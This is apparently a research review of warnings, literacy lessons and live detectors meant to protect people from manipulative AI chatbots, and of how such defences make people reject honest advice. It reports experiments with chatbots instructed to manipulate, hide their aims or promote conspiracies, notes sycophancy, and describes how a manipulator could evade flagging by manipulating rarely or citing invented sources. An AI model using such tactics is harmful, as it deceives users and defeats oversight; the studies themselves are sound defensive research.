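DISARM took its labels from a plan that the agent had to write before each reply. The plan committed the agent to at most one manipulation tactic and one hidden aim. Smith and colleagues chose this design to test the effect of labels without depending on how well software detects manipulation. An ordinary user's software would not have such plans, because a company with a manipulative chatbot would be unlikely to share them.

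Smith and colleagues also tried to detect manipulation from the text alone. Two of them independently labeled 100 replies, and they measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the two annotators ranged from 0.352 to 0.486. An automatic classifier based on a language model agreed with them at close to chance level, with kappa between 0.010 and 0.106, so they abandoned the classifier.

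The 78 percent reduction therefore applies to labels based on unusually good information. A better classifier would not fully solve the problem, because even the human annotators disagreed about many replies. Without agreed answers, developers can't easily train a classifier or measure how often it is wrong.

AI Watchdog did use a working classifier, but its task was easier. The researchers had scripted the manipulation to fit five broad categories, and their two human coders mostly agreed on whether it was present (kappa 0.78). In the group that could dismiss the warnings, the classifier missed an average of 1.27 of the ten manipulative replies and wrongly flagged an average of 4.07 of the 18 ordinary ones. That gives a hit rate of 87 percent, a false-alarm rate of 23 percent and a d′ of about 1.9.

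About two thirds of the warnings in that group were correct, but only because more than a third of the chatbot's replies were manipulative. If the share were 5 percent and the classifier performed equally well, it would correctly identify about 44 manipulative replies in every 1,000 replies and raise about 215 false alarms, so only about one warning in six would be right. Users might start to ignore the warnings, or they might believe them and distrust many honest replies. These figures assume that the chatbot followed its script, but the coders found that it hadn't done so perfectly.

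### The missing honest AI

None of the four studies tested what a warning does when the AI is honest. Orchinik and Rand's participants all talked to an AI instructed to change their minds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used the same one-sided chatbot in every group. Smith and colleagues' participants all interacted with an agent that had a harmful aim, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues' participants all interacted with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them.

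In signal detection terms, these experiments show something like a change in the hit rate but don't measure the false-alarm rate. Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced attitude change by about half. This could have happened because people discounted everything the chatbot said by half, or because they learned to discount only one-sided arguments. Distinguishing these explanations would require an AI that gives accurate, balanced information, and the experiment didn't include one.

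The AI Watchdog experiment came closest to including this comparison, because people also made some choices after ordinary replies. But Poonsiriwong and colleagues report compliance only for choices made after manipulative replies. If people who saw live warnings had accepted ordinary suggestions as often as the unwarned group did, that would be some evidence of better discernment. Even then, those suggestions would have come from a chatbot that manipulated people elsewhere in the conversation.

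*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an earlier experiment on warnings about an AI that was instructed to tell the truth. The 2,144 participants were Americans who held a common misconception about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the view most economists hold, without making up evidence. Some participants read a warning about bias before the conversation.

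| Warning | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| ChatGPT's training data favors the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus its chief executive's links to the other party | 0.86 |

The stronger partisan warning reduced the correction by 28 percent and cut the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. People who read it also wrote more and argued back more. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true statements about the chief executive, Sam Altman, but showed each side different ones. Republicans read about Altman's donations to Democrats, and Democrats read about a donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. True facts selected to make a source look hostile therefore made people resist an accurate correction.

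A fourth group read a more even-handed warning, which said that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to prevent it and are not the final word on disputed issues. It had no detectable effect on how well the correction worked, and the reported margin of error suggests that it removed at most about a sixth of the benefit. This suggests that a general caution need not make people reject accurate information. But unlike Orchinik and Rand's warning, it did not say that someone might have told the AI to manipulate them, so the two warnings could affect trust in honest AI differently. DiGiuseppe and Robison didn't test their warnings on a manipulative AI, so nobody knows whether the even-handed one offers any protection.

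### What a warning could cost

AI persuasion can benefit people, most clearly when it corrects false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with an AI that offered evidence against it. Their belief fell substantially, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two more experiments with 2,193 people to find out why this works. In the second, average belief among people who discussed their theory with the AI fell by 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 1.4 points among people who talked to an AI about something unrelated. Evidence seems to be the main reason. In the first experiment, belief fell by 10.9 points after the standard conversation but by only 3.8 when the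 AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned arguments.

The method also works on new conspiracy theories, though less strongly. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested it within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. People's belief in their own theories about these events fell by about seven points more than it did after an unrelated conversation. One to two months later, belief in other conspiracy theories was lower on some measures but not on others.

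Warnings roughly halved political persuasion. The table assumes that a warning would also halve the effect of these conversations, though no experiment has shown this. It uses the results of the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, after subtracting the 1.4-point change that occurred without any discussion of the theory.

| | No warning | Warning halves the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in belief due to the conversation | 13.2 points | 6.6 points |
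| Average belief afterwards | 65.9 | 72.5 |
| Believers who end up below the midpoint, per 1,000 | 231 | about 123 |

The warning would reduce each person's correction by 6.6 points on average. If it also halved the number of believers who come to think their theory is more likely false than true, that number would fall by about 108 for every 1,000 believers.

Some evidence suggests that the real loss would be smaller. Costello and colleagues told one group in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief in that group fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 after the standard conversation. The experiment could detect only large differences, but the analysis estimated a probability of 97 percent or more that at least half of the effect survived. Knowing the AI's aim therefore seems to have weakened this factual debunking less than it weakened the political chatbot in Rauchfleisch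 and Jungherr's experiment. People may be able to discount one-sided campaigning while still accepting good evidence. But the two experiments differed in topic, country and wording, and only participants in the political experiment were told that the AI had been instructed to hide its aim.

A loss of general trust in AI might also weaken the correction somewhat. Across three experiments, the conversations reduced belief by about 2.1 points more for each extra point of trust in AI on a seven-point scale. If trust caused that difference, a 0.4-point fall in trust, roughly what Smith and colleagues saw on several items in the DISARM group, would shrink the correction by a little under one point. People with low trust in AI still changed their beliefs substantially.

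The same kind of conversation can spread conspiracy theories. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that AI models instructed to mislead people raised their belief in conspiracy theories and that, on average, debunking changed belief no more than promoting a theory did. A warning that halved both effects would help overall only if misleading conversations did more total harm than debunking conversations did good. If raising belief by one point does as much harm as lowering it by one point does good, the warning would help if misleading conversations were more common and do harm if debunking conversations were.

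Manipulation by AI may be rare in everyday use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version that secretly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved other users' views by 0.36. The secret version had little effect because the subject seldom came up. A permanent warning on an everyday chatbot would therefore appear mostly beside ordinary answers, where the greater danger may be that people reject correct advice.

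## Rejecting correct AI advice and genuine help

Overreliance on AI means following its advice when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting its advice when it is right. Most lessons about AI are meant to reduce overreliance. Researchers test whether these lessons also cause underreliance by giving people questions with known answers and controlling when the AI is right.

### Two reliance rates

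It seems natural to count how often people end up agreeing with correct advice and disagreeing with incorrect advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, point out that this count mixes people who accepted good advice with people who had the same answer already. They ask for one answer before the advice and another after it, and use only the cases where the person and the AI first disagreed and one of them was right. This gives two rates:

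- Relative AI reliance is the share of people who switch to the AI's answer, among those who were first wrong when the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of people who keep their own answer, among those who were first right when the AI was wrong.

Ideally, people would follow correct AI advice and reject wrong advice 100 percent of the time. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100 percent on the first rate and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. If rejecting wrong advice counts as a hit, the second rate is the hit rate, and the false-alarm rate, which is how often people reject correct advice, is 100 percent minus the first.

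Suppose a person working alone answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an AI answers 800 correctly. Both are right on 500 questions and both are wrong on 100, so only the AI is right on 300 and only the person is right on 100. A lesson about AI errors then makes the person more wary of the AI.

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Switches when only the AI is right | 210 of 300 (70%) | 165 of 300 (55%) |
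| Holds firm when only the person is right | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |
| Correct final answers | 760 | 735 |

The last row includes the 500 questions that both got right and assumes that people keep an answer the AI shares. The lesson prevents 20 mistakes and causes 45. An evaluation that used only wrong advice would show resistance rising from 50 to 70 percent. The person also becomes slightly better at telling good advice from bad (d′ rises from 0.52 to 0.65), but ends up with fewer correct answers because the AI is right in three quarters of the disagreements. If the person were right in 300 of the disagreements and the AI in 100, the same lesson would prevent 60 mistakes and cause 15. A lesson written for an error-prone chatbot can therefore become harmful as the chatbot improves, even if people respond to the lesson in the same way.

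Schemmer and colleagues add that people can tell good advice from bad only if the AI's errors follow some pattern. If the errors are random, people do best by always following an AI that is more accurate than they are and never following one that is less accurate.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians who had received no special lesson answered 16 questions each. They then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They switched to the assistant's correct answer in 110 of 171 cases (64.3 percent) and kept their own correct answer in 31 of 48 (64.6 percent).

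The two rates are almost equal, but the doctors ignored correct advice 61 times and gave in to wrong advice only 17 times. They were more likely to follow both correct and wrong advice when they thought that at least one source supported the assistant's answer. They accepted correct advice 76.9 percent of the time when they saw such support and 34.0 percent when they did not. When the advice was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 34.8 percent of the time when they saw support and 92.0 percent when they did not. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the quality of the sources at random, so the questions themselves may explain part of these differences.

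Students can also be too reluctant to accept help. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analyzes 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during quizzes. In 46 of them, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly, which was more common than following an incorrect one. In another 66, they followed correct guidance but still answered wrongly.

### What lessons about AI do to both rates

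Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. One group read a general introduction to ChatGPT. The other read the same introduction plus an explanation of how ChatGPT works, what it gets wrong and how to use it well, which took about three and a half minutes longer. All the students then worked on eight math puzzles, each with a suggestion from ChatGPT. Four of the suggestions were right and four were wrong.

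| | General introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong suggestions | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Ignored correct suggestions | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall in the first row was not statistically significant, but the rise in the second was (p = 0.025). Calculated from these averages, d′ fell from 0.73 to 0.37 and c fell from 0.51 to 0.15. The students became more suspicious and, if anything, worse at telling good suggestions from bad.

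These percentages are not the two reliance rates, because the students gave no answer before seeing ChatGPT's. The design also put students who rejected a suggestion at a disadvantage. They had to choose from four other answers, because Puppart and Aru had removed ChatGPT's. A student who rejected a suggestion in order to work out the puzzle independently, and then reached the same answer as ChatGPT, could not choose it.

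Students rejected wrong suggestions 69 times but found the right answer in only 22 of those cases. Even when a lesson makes people doubt bad advice, they still have to solve the problem they wanted help with.

Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, since that should also have reduced the use of wrong suggestions. But the use of wrong suggestions did fall by seven points, and a trial with 36 people is too small to distinguish that from no change or a much larger fall, so general aversion remains a reasonable explanation. It also fits the finding that students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong suggestions but ignored more correct ones.

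Other short texts have done better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance, and another experiment in which reminders to verify an AI's answers did the same. Puppart and Aru's own result is therefore a warning about what a lesson can do rather than an estimate of the usual effect.

Simply telling people to be skeptical has a poorer record. TRR 318, a German research center, summarizes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified geometric shapes with the help of an AI. The AI's advice got worse over time, yet urging people to be skeptical did not improve their performance and tended to harm it. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports that this familiar notice failed in a randomized trial on clinical decisions.

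More detailed risk messages can lower trust in AI without helping people decide when to doubt it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), messages about the risks of using AI for health information reduced trust in it by 0.45 standard deviations, but overall, people did not become more confident about when to rely on it. Those who already knew more about AI did gain confidence, while those who knew less lost more trust and gained no confidence. The experiment doesn't show whether either group made better choices, since people can be confident and wrong. But it suggests that warnings are most useful to people who can already judge which answers to doubt.

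People may also rely on AI even when they know it can give them incorrect information. Software engineering students interviewed for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) did so, some of them under deadlines that left little time to check. Such students would learn little from another warning that AI makes mistakes.

### Lessons with practice

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result from a longer lesson for younger pupils, a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models work and fail, then practiced judging prompts, checking answers and revising their prompts. Two days later, they solved six science problems with an AI model. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which either included the necessary details or left some out.

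Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5 percent of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7 percent in the control group. They also accepted fewer of the good prompts, 74.4 percent compared with 79.2 percent, but that difference was not reliable. They distinguished more sharply between the answers that good and poor prompts produced, and scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 against 10.3 out of 20). So the workshop made pupils more selective without clearly making them reject more good prompts, although the gain in d′, a measure of how well they told good prompts from poor ones, from 0.28 to 0.53 could be due to chance.

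The workshop may also have made rejecting a good prompt less harmful. Pupils in the control group did worse on problems where they replaced a good prompt with their own than on problems where they accepted one. Pupils from the workshop did not do worse, presumably because they knew what a replacement needed to include.

This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial because Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Most of the measures also concern what pupils asked the AI, so they are only indirect evidence of how pupils treat correct advice.

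Training can also improve the advice itself. AI models tend to agree with what users have already said, so a user who mentions a wrong answer may get it back as advice. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, had 60 people rank items for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. A lesson on prompting that covered this tendency reduced how often the assistant copied people's wrong rankings, but didn't eliminate the problem. Unlike a warning, such a lesson leaves people with less bad advice to reject.

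Another way to limit false alarms is to teach people which questions are risky. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, tested a short animation and a set of images on 592 Australian adults without a university education. Both made people less willing to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk health problems but didn't change their willingness to ask about lower-risk ones. Willingness was self-reported, and the trial didn't measure whether ChatGPT would have answered the higher-risk questions correctly.

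Even long training leaves people vulnerable to bad advice. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Those who could consult a version of ChatGPT with deliberate errors still reasoned significantly worse than those who could consult an error-free version. Because all the physicians had taken the training, the trial doesn't show whether it helped.

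The wider research on reliance is just as mixed. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers on AI-assisted decisions, which tested lessons and other measures, such as explanations of the AI's reasoning. They counted seven with positive effects on appropriate reliance, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so the results may not apply to people who know the subject. They also warn that people's stated trust in an AI doesn't show whether they follow it at the right times. A lesson that lowers trust on a questionnaire may have made people more careful, more dismissive or neither.

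### Assistants that are always wrong

Too little suspicion can be just as harmful, especially when people can't find out whether the advice was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this problem. People answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and could change their answers. The researchers told the AI advisors which answer to argue for and allowed them to make things up.

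In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average. The AI always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many of the students who talked with it gave up their correct answer.

| The AI's first four answers | Students saw the correct answers | Students did not |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 67% | 38% |
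| All wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who received feedback learned to resist the assistant that had misled them. Without feedback, 48 percent abandoned an answer they had been nearly certain of after talking to an assistant that had been wrong every time. The figure in the comparison condition was 38 percent, but the difference was not reliable, so the assistant's record had no detectable effect. In an earlier experiment without feedback, people followed an always-wrong assistant about as often as an always-right one, even though they said afterwards that the always-wrong one had made more errors.

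The instructions had already given these people a general warning that "the advisor may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically. Many still gave up correct answers. Every participant received this advice, so the experiments can't show whether it helped a little.

Feedback also has a drawback, because the students most likely to give up a correct answer were those who had seen the AI get four questions right. They had good reason to trust it, and that trust made its wrong fifth answer more harmful. Learned distrust may instead lead people to reject correct answers. In the first experiment, the AI gave about half of the participants a truthful answer to the fifth question. That answer was more persuasive when the assistant had a mixed record than when it had always been wrong. People who had learned to distrust an assistant may have stopped judging its latest argument on its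 merits, though there were only 37 people in that group.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, and its final question makes it possible to work out both reliance rates.

| Advisor | Switched when the advisor was right | Held firm when the advisor was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 78% | 37% |
| Another participant | 65% | 67% |

People were more willing to follow the AI than human advisors, whether the advice was right or wrong. They seem to have judged human advice more accurately than the AI's, but this difference was not statistically reliable. The human advisors also knew much less and wrote far shorter messages.

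A lesson that made people more reluctant to follow AI would have helped many of these participants, because Jones and colleagues had built their assistants to mislead. It would probably have harmed the dermatologists, whose assistant was usually right and who already missed good advice in far more cases than they accepted bad advice.

### Labels on true and caring messages

Labeling content as AI-generated can act as a warning even when nobody intends it to. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label lowered people's ratings of a headline's accuracy and their willingness to share it, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false.

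Participants took "AI-generated" to mean that an AI had written the headline with no human supervision, not that the headline was false. That would be a fair reason for some doubt if it were true. But a newspaper that used AI only to shorten a reporter's headline would lose trust for something it hadn't done. A label that explained what the AI did might prevent this.

Labels also change how people receive emotional support. Yin, Jia and Wakslak report in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024) that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they learned a message came from AI. Rubin, Li and colleagues found a similar penalty in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), which covers nine studies with 6,282 participants. People rated AI-written replies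 as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. The effect came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

Some of this reaction is reasonable, because part of the comfort in a kind message is knowing that someone took the trouble to write it. But practical advice, such as a suggestion that a distressed person call a friend, is as good or bad from an AI as it would be from a human. These studies measured how people felt about the replies, so they don't show whether an AI label would stop anyone from following such advice.

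Warnings also do not necessarily stop people from turning to AI for company. In the experiment on health risk messages, people's preferences between AI and web search shifted for medical questions, but they still preferred AI for emotional companionship.

### Real emails and real offers of help

Fraud training raises the same problem with messages from people and institutions. The large UC San Diego Health trial described earlier counted only how often people fell for fake emails. Some older phishing experiments also included genuine messages, and their results differ.

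In *Who Falls for Phish?* (2010), Sheng, Holbrook and colleagues had 1,001 people role-play an office worker dealing with email. Training materials made them 40 percent less likely to enter information on phishing pages. Some of the materials also made people slightly less likely to click on legitimate links. This side effect was small compared with the benefit, but most people receive far more legitimate links than phishing ones.

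Kumaraguru, Cranshaw and colleagues found no such side effect in *School of Phish* (2009). They sent simulated phishing emails to 515 people at Carnegie Mellon University and immediately showed a short lesson to anyone who fell for one. The lesson still protected people 28 days later, and it did not make them less willing to click on links in legitimate messages. This may be because the lesson was about a mistake the person had just made, so it warned them about a particular kind of email rather than email in general. The setting was also different, as this experiment took place in people's own inboxes and the other was a role-play.

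People can ignore a genuine email for reasons other than distrust. In the link-inspection experiment described earlier, people dealt with fewer legitimate emails, but some may have trusted the emails and found the extra step too much trouble.

People may fail to act on a message for reasons other than distrust, which matters for every study that infers distrust from inaction. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* (Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis, 2016) used signal detection theory to compare how people judge emails with what they decide to do about them, and found that performance on the two tasks differed. Someone may call a message suspicious in a test and still answer it at work, or believe it and never get around to replying.

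There is direct evidence that some training makes people reject correct suggestions and legitimate links. In the experiments with AI labels, people also rated true headlines and supportive replies lower when they carried the label. None of these experiments tracked whether trained people later turned down a doctor's advice, a call from their bank's fraud team or an offer of help from a crisis service. Such refusals are plausible, because these messages are often unexpected, urgent and emotional, like the scams that people learn to avoid. But people have chances to correct these mistakes in real life that they don't have in a test. Someone who ignores a real email from their bank may see the same notice on its website, and a friend whose offer of help is met with suspicion can explain it in person.

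The harm is likely to be greatest when the sender gets only one chance or the recipient distrusts every follow-up. Someone who mistakes a genuine fraud warning for a scam may dismiss the second warning too, and can lose more money with each day of delay. Researchers could look for this harm by comparing how trained and untrained people respond to genuine fraud warnings. A low response rate would not necessarily mean harm, since some people would ignore the email and phone the bank instead.

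## Designing defences that keep warranted trust

A defence keeps warranted trust if people who use it reject more manipulation without rejecting many more honest messages. Practice on true items can help, and so can a way of checking messages that doesn't depend on how they are written. AI developers can also make honest systems easier to recognize, although manipulative systems can copy many of the features that people would recognize them by.

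### Practice with feedback

In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) added a short exercise to the games *Bad News* and *Harmony Square*, the second of which has players spread discord in a peaceful town. After playing, people judged several true and false posts or headlines and immediately learned whether they were right.

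Two of the six experiments randomly assigned some people to receive feedback. In one, 191 people rated 12 posts, played *Bad News* and then rated 12 new posts. Half of them got feedback on the new ratings. A week later, everyone rated the original posts again. Players who had received feedback lowered their ratings of false posts by 0.56 standard deviations more than the other players did, and raised their ratings of true posts by 1.03 standard deviations more.

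That experiment praised only emphatic answers, such as a 1 or 2 out of 7 for a false post. People may have learned to use the ends of the scale, which would widen the gap between their ratings of true and false posts without making them better at telling the two apart. The other randomized experiment, with just over 300 people in Britain, included a group who learned only whether their rating was on the right side of the midpoint. They still improved more than players without feedback, by 0.35 standard deviations on false posts and 0.47 on true ones. A group who also had to name the manipulation technique improved on true posts but not reliably on false ones, perhaps because guessing the technique distracted them from judging reliability.

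The other four experiments took place in the public versions of the games. The table shows how average reliability ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed after play.

| Game | Players | Feedback | False items | True items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmony Square* | 257 | No | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| *Harmony Square* | 302 | Yes | −0.19 | +0.77 |
| *Bad News* | 960 | No | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| *Bad News* | 930 | Yes | −0.26 | +0.20 |
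| *Bad News*, second set of headlines | 419 | Yes | −0.18 | +0.19 |
| *Bad News*, *Harmony Square* headlines | 882 | Yes | −0.16 | +0.36 |

Without feedback, players lost nearly as much trust in true items as in false ones. With feedback, their trust in true items rose, and their trust in false items fell less than it did without feedback. Feedback therefore improved discernment by helping players recognise real news. *Harmony Square* players who marked a real headline as misleading saw a reminder that "sometimes a headline is just a headline", which is similar to the reminder that persuasive wording doesn't prove a claim false.

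An ROC analysis found reliable gains in discernment in three of these four experiments, ranging from 0.06 to 0.39 standard deviations. The comparisons are weaker than in a randomized trial because people with and without feedback played in different weeks, and two experiments had no group without feedback. Everyone had also played a game first, so the results don't show whether the exercise would work alone.

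The same exercise could suit fraud training. Trainees would judge real bank alerts alongside scams and find out when they had rejected a genuine one. The genuine examples would need to include urgent and frightening messages, which are easy to mistake for scams.

### Teaching signs of reliability

Most tip lists tell people only what to distrust. Signs of reliability are more common in honest messages than in manipulative ones, so noticing one should reduce suspicion. Suppose 80 percent of reliable news sites publish corrections and 20 percent of unreliable ones do. A corrections page then has a likelihood ratio for unreliability of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A reader who thinks an unfamiliar site has a 40 percent chance of being unreliable should lower that estimate to about 14 percent on finding the page.

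The general reason for teaching such signs comes from Pfänder and Altay, who argue that if people reject too much true news, interventions should aim to increase trust in reliable information. *I Think This News Is Accurate*, an experiment on sharing headlines, gives some indirect support for this. Asking people to endorse a headline's accuracy made them more willing to share real news and widened the gap between their willingness to share real and fake news. An alert about fake news did not reliably change that gap. The experiment measured sharing rather than belief, and it didn't teach people any signs of reliability.

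Unreliable sites can copy signs of reliability, just as propagandists can avoid known warning signs. If unreliable sites had corrections pages as often as reliable ones, finding one would not help readers tell the two kinds of site apart. A better lesson would teach people to check whether a site corrects serious mistakes, which is harder to fake.

### Checking sources instead of style

*Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions*, an experiment with 1,336 people, compared several kinds of lesson. Learning to look for clues within a news item, such as unusual formatting, made people more skeptical of both true and false news. Learning to consult outside sources made them trust true news more and believe false news less. One likely reason is that an outside source can confirm a report as well as refute it, while a suspicious feature can only count against it.

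Lateral reading is one way to do this. The reader leaves a page to find out what other sites say about its source, as professional fact-checkers do. In *Judging a text by its author*, Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) combined 64 controlled studies of lessons on assessing sources. The lessons improved people's skill by an average of 0.42 standard deviations, and those on lateral reading had the largest effects. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a loss of 0.33 to a gain of 1.17. The average also combines different measures of skill, so it doesn't show whether people came to trust good sources more.

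*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) tested two lessons in a nationally representative sample of 2,666 German adults. One taught lateral reading, and the other taught people to search for evidence about a specific claim. Both lessons improved discernment slightly, though some of the improvements were not statistically distinguishable from zero. On average, lateral reading reduced trust in untrustworthy sources, while claim search increased trust in trustworthy ones. Teaching both might therefore reduce both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust, but the trial did not test the combination.

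Two weeks later, the trained groups no longer differed reliably from the control group. Discernment had improved in every group, including the control group, so the trained groups had not necessarily forgotten the lessons. Taking the test may itself have been useful practice. The trial found no evidence of a lasting advantage from a single lesson, or of backfire effects.

Checking sources takes time, and a search may lead to another AI's answer. Li and Aral (2025) ran 11,372 Google searches in seven countries for *Human Trust in AI Search* and found that 49 percent of those phrased as questions returned an AI-written answer. Someone who uses a search engine to check a chatbot's claim may therefore mistake another AI's summary for independent evidence. Training has to teach people to open the original source.

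### Confirming through another channel

When a message claims to come from a bank or a government agency, the most useful check is often to contact that organisation through a number or website the recipient already knows. The recipient then doesn't have to judge whether the message sounds manipulative.

Suppose 30 of every 100 calls about suspicious account activity are fraudulent. When customers hang up and phone the number on their card, the bank confirms 90 percent of the genuine calls and mistakenly confirms 1 percent of the fraudulent ones.

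| What the customer does | Fraudulent calls trusted | Genuine calls rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts every call | 30 | 0 |
| Rejects every call | 0 | 70 |
| Hangs up and phones the bank | 0.3 | 7 |

The check is so effective because genuine callers usually pass it and impostors almost never do. Its d′, the signal detection measure of how well it separates the two, is about 3.6. These figures are invented, and they assume that everyone makes the second call. A customer who hangs up and never phones has rejected the call without checking it, so a trial of this advice should count how many people complete the check.

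Senders can make their messages easier to verify. A bank could leave links out of its fraud alerts and tell customers to phone the number on their card. A scammer who copied that wording would send victims to the real bank, which could expose the fraud. An evacuation alert leaves less time for a phone call, so authorities could publish the same warning on a website and on local radio, where residents can confirm it within seconds.

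A second answer from the same chatbot is not independent confirmation. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models were more confident in an answer when it was their own than when it came from a user. For some incorrect answers, confidence was close to zero when the user had given the answer but as high as 60 percent when the model had.

### Live flags on AI replies

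Live warnings, such as those in DISARM and AI Watchdog, can reduce a manipulative chatbot's influence, but even a fairly accurate detector will often flag honest replies. Suppose a detector has 80 percent sensitivity, which means it flags 80 percent of manipulative replies, and 90 percent specificity, which means it leaves 90 percent of honest replies unflagged. If 5 percent of replies are manipulative, 1,000 replies give these results:

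| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative replies | 40 | 10 |
| Honest replies | 95 | 855 |

About 70 percent of the flags (95 of 135) fall on honest replies, so a user who rejected every flagged reply would lose more than two honest replies for each manipulative one avoided. For nine in ten flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, the share of honest replies wrongly flagged would have to fall from 10 percent to about 0.5 percent.

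The flags are still useful, because a flagged reply has a 30 percent chance of being manipulative, compared with about 1 percent for an unflagged one. The label should suggest checking the reply rather than call it manipulative, since most flagged replies are not. It could also show the words that triggered the flag, so that users can judge for themselves.

Combining flags across a conversation could work better. Suppose 5 percent of chatbots manipulate users in every reply, the rest are always honest, and the detector's mistakes are independent. If the software warned users only after flagging at least five of ten replies, it would catch more than 99 percent of the manipulative chatbots and wrongly warn about fewer than 0.2 percent of the honest ones. About 97 percent of its warnings would be correct.

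A detector's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If it mistakes a warm tone for manipulation, it may do so in every reply from a kind and honest chatbot. A careful manipulator could also avoid the warning by manipulating rarely. A chatbot that manipulated in two of ten replies would trigger it about 3 percent of the time. To catch such cases, the software could still show single flags less prominently than the warning, but users would then see more false alarms.

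### How an honest AI system could earn trust

An honest AI system can give people reasons to trust it by citing sources they can check, stating its uncertainty accurately, disclosing its interests and linking emotional language to facts. These features are useful only if they help people tell good advice from bad. A feature that makes people trust every answer more would increase overreliance.

Linking to sources is among the best-supported defences. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 Americans saw answers from a fictional assistant that was right half the time. Each person saw answers with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the assistant, and the d′ calculated from those rates.

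| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, probably because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people answer incorrectly. Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, even though people clicked on any links only about a quarter of the time. Even with sources, people were still close to chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

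The sources in that experiment were real and mostly accurate. Li and Aral also tested broken and invented links, in an experiment on AI search results with 4,927 Americans. These links increased trust about as much as valid ones did. A deceptive system can therefore gain trust from false citations as long as few people open them. An independent program could open each link and check that the page contains the cited fact. This would catch invented sources, but not a system that cited only the evidence for one side.

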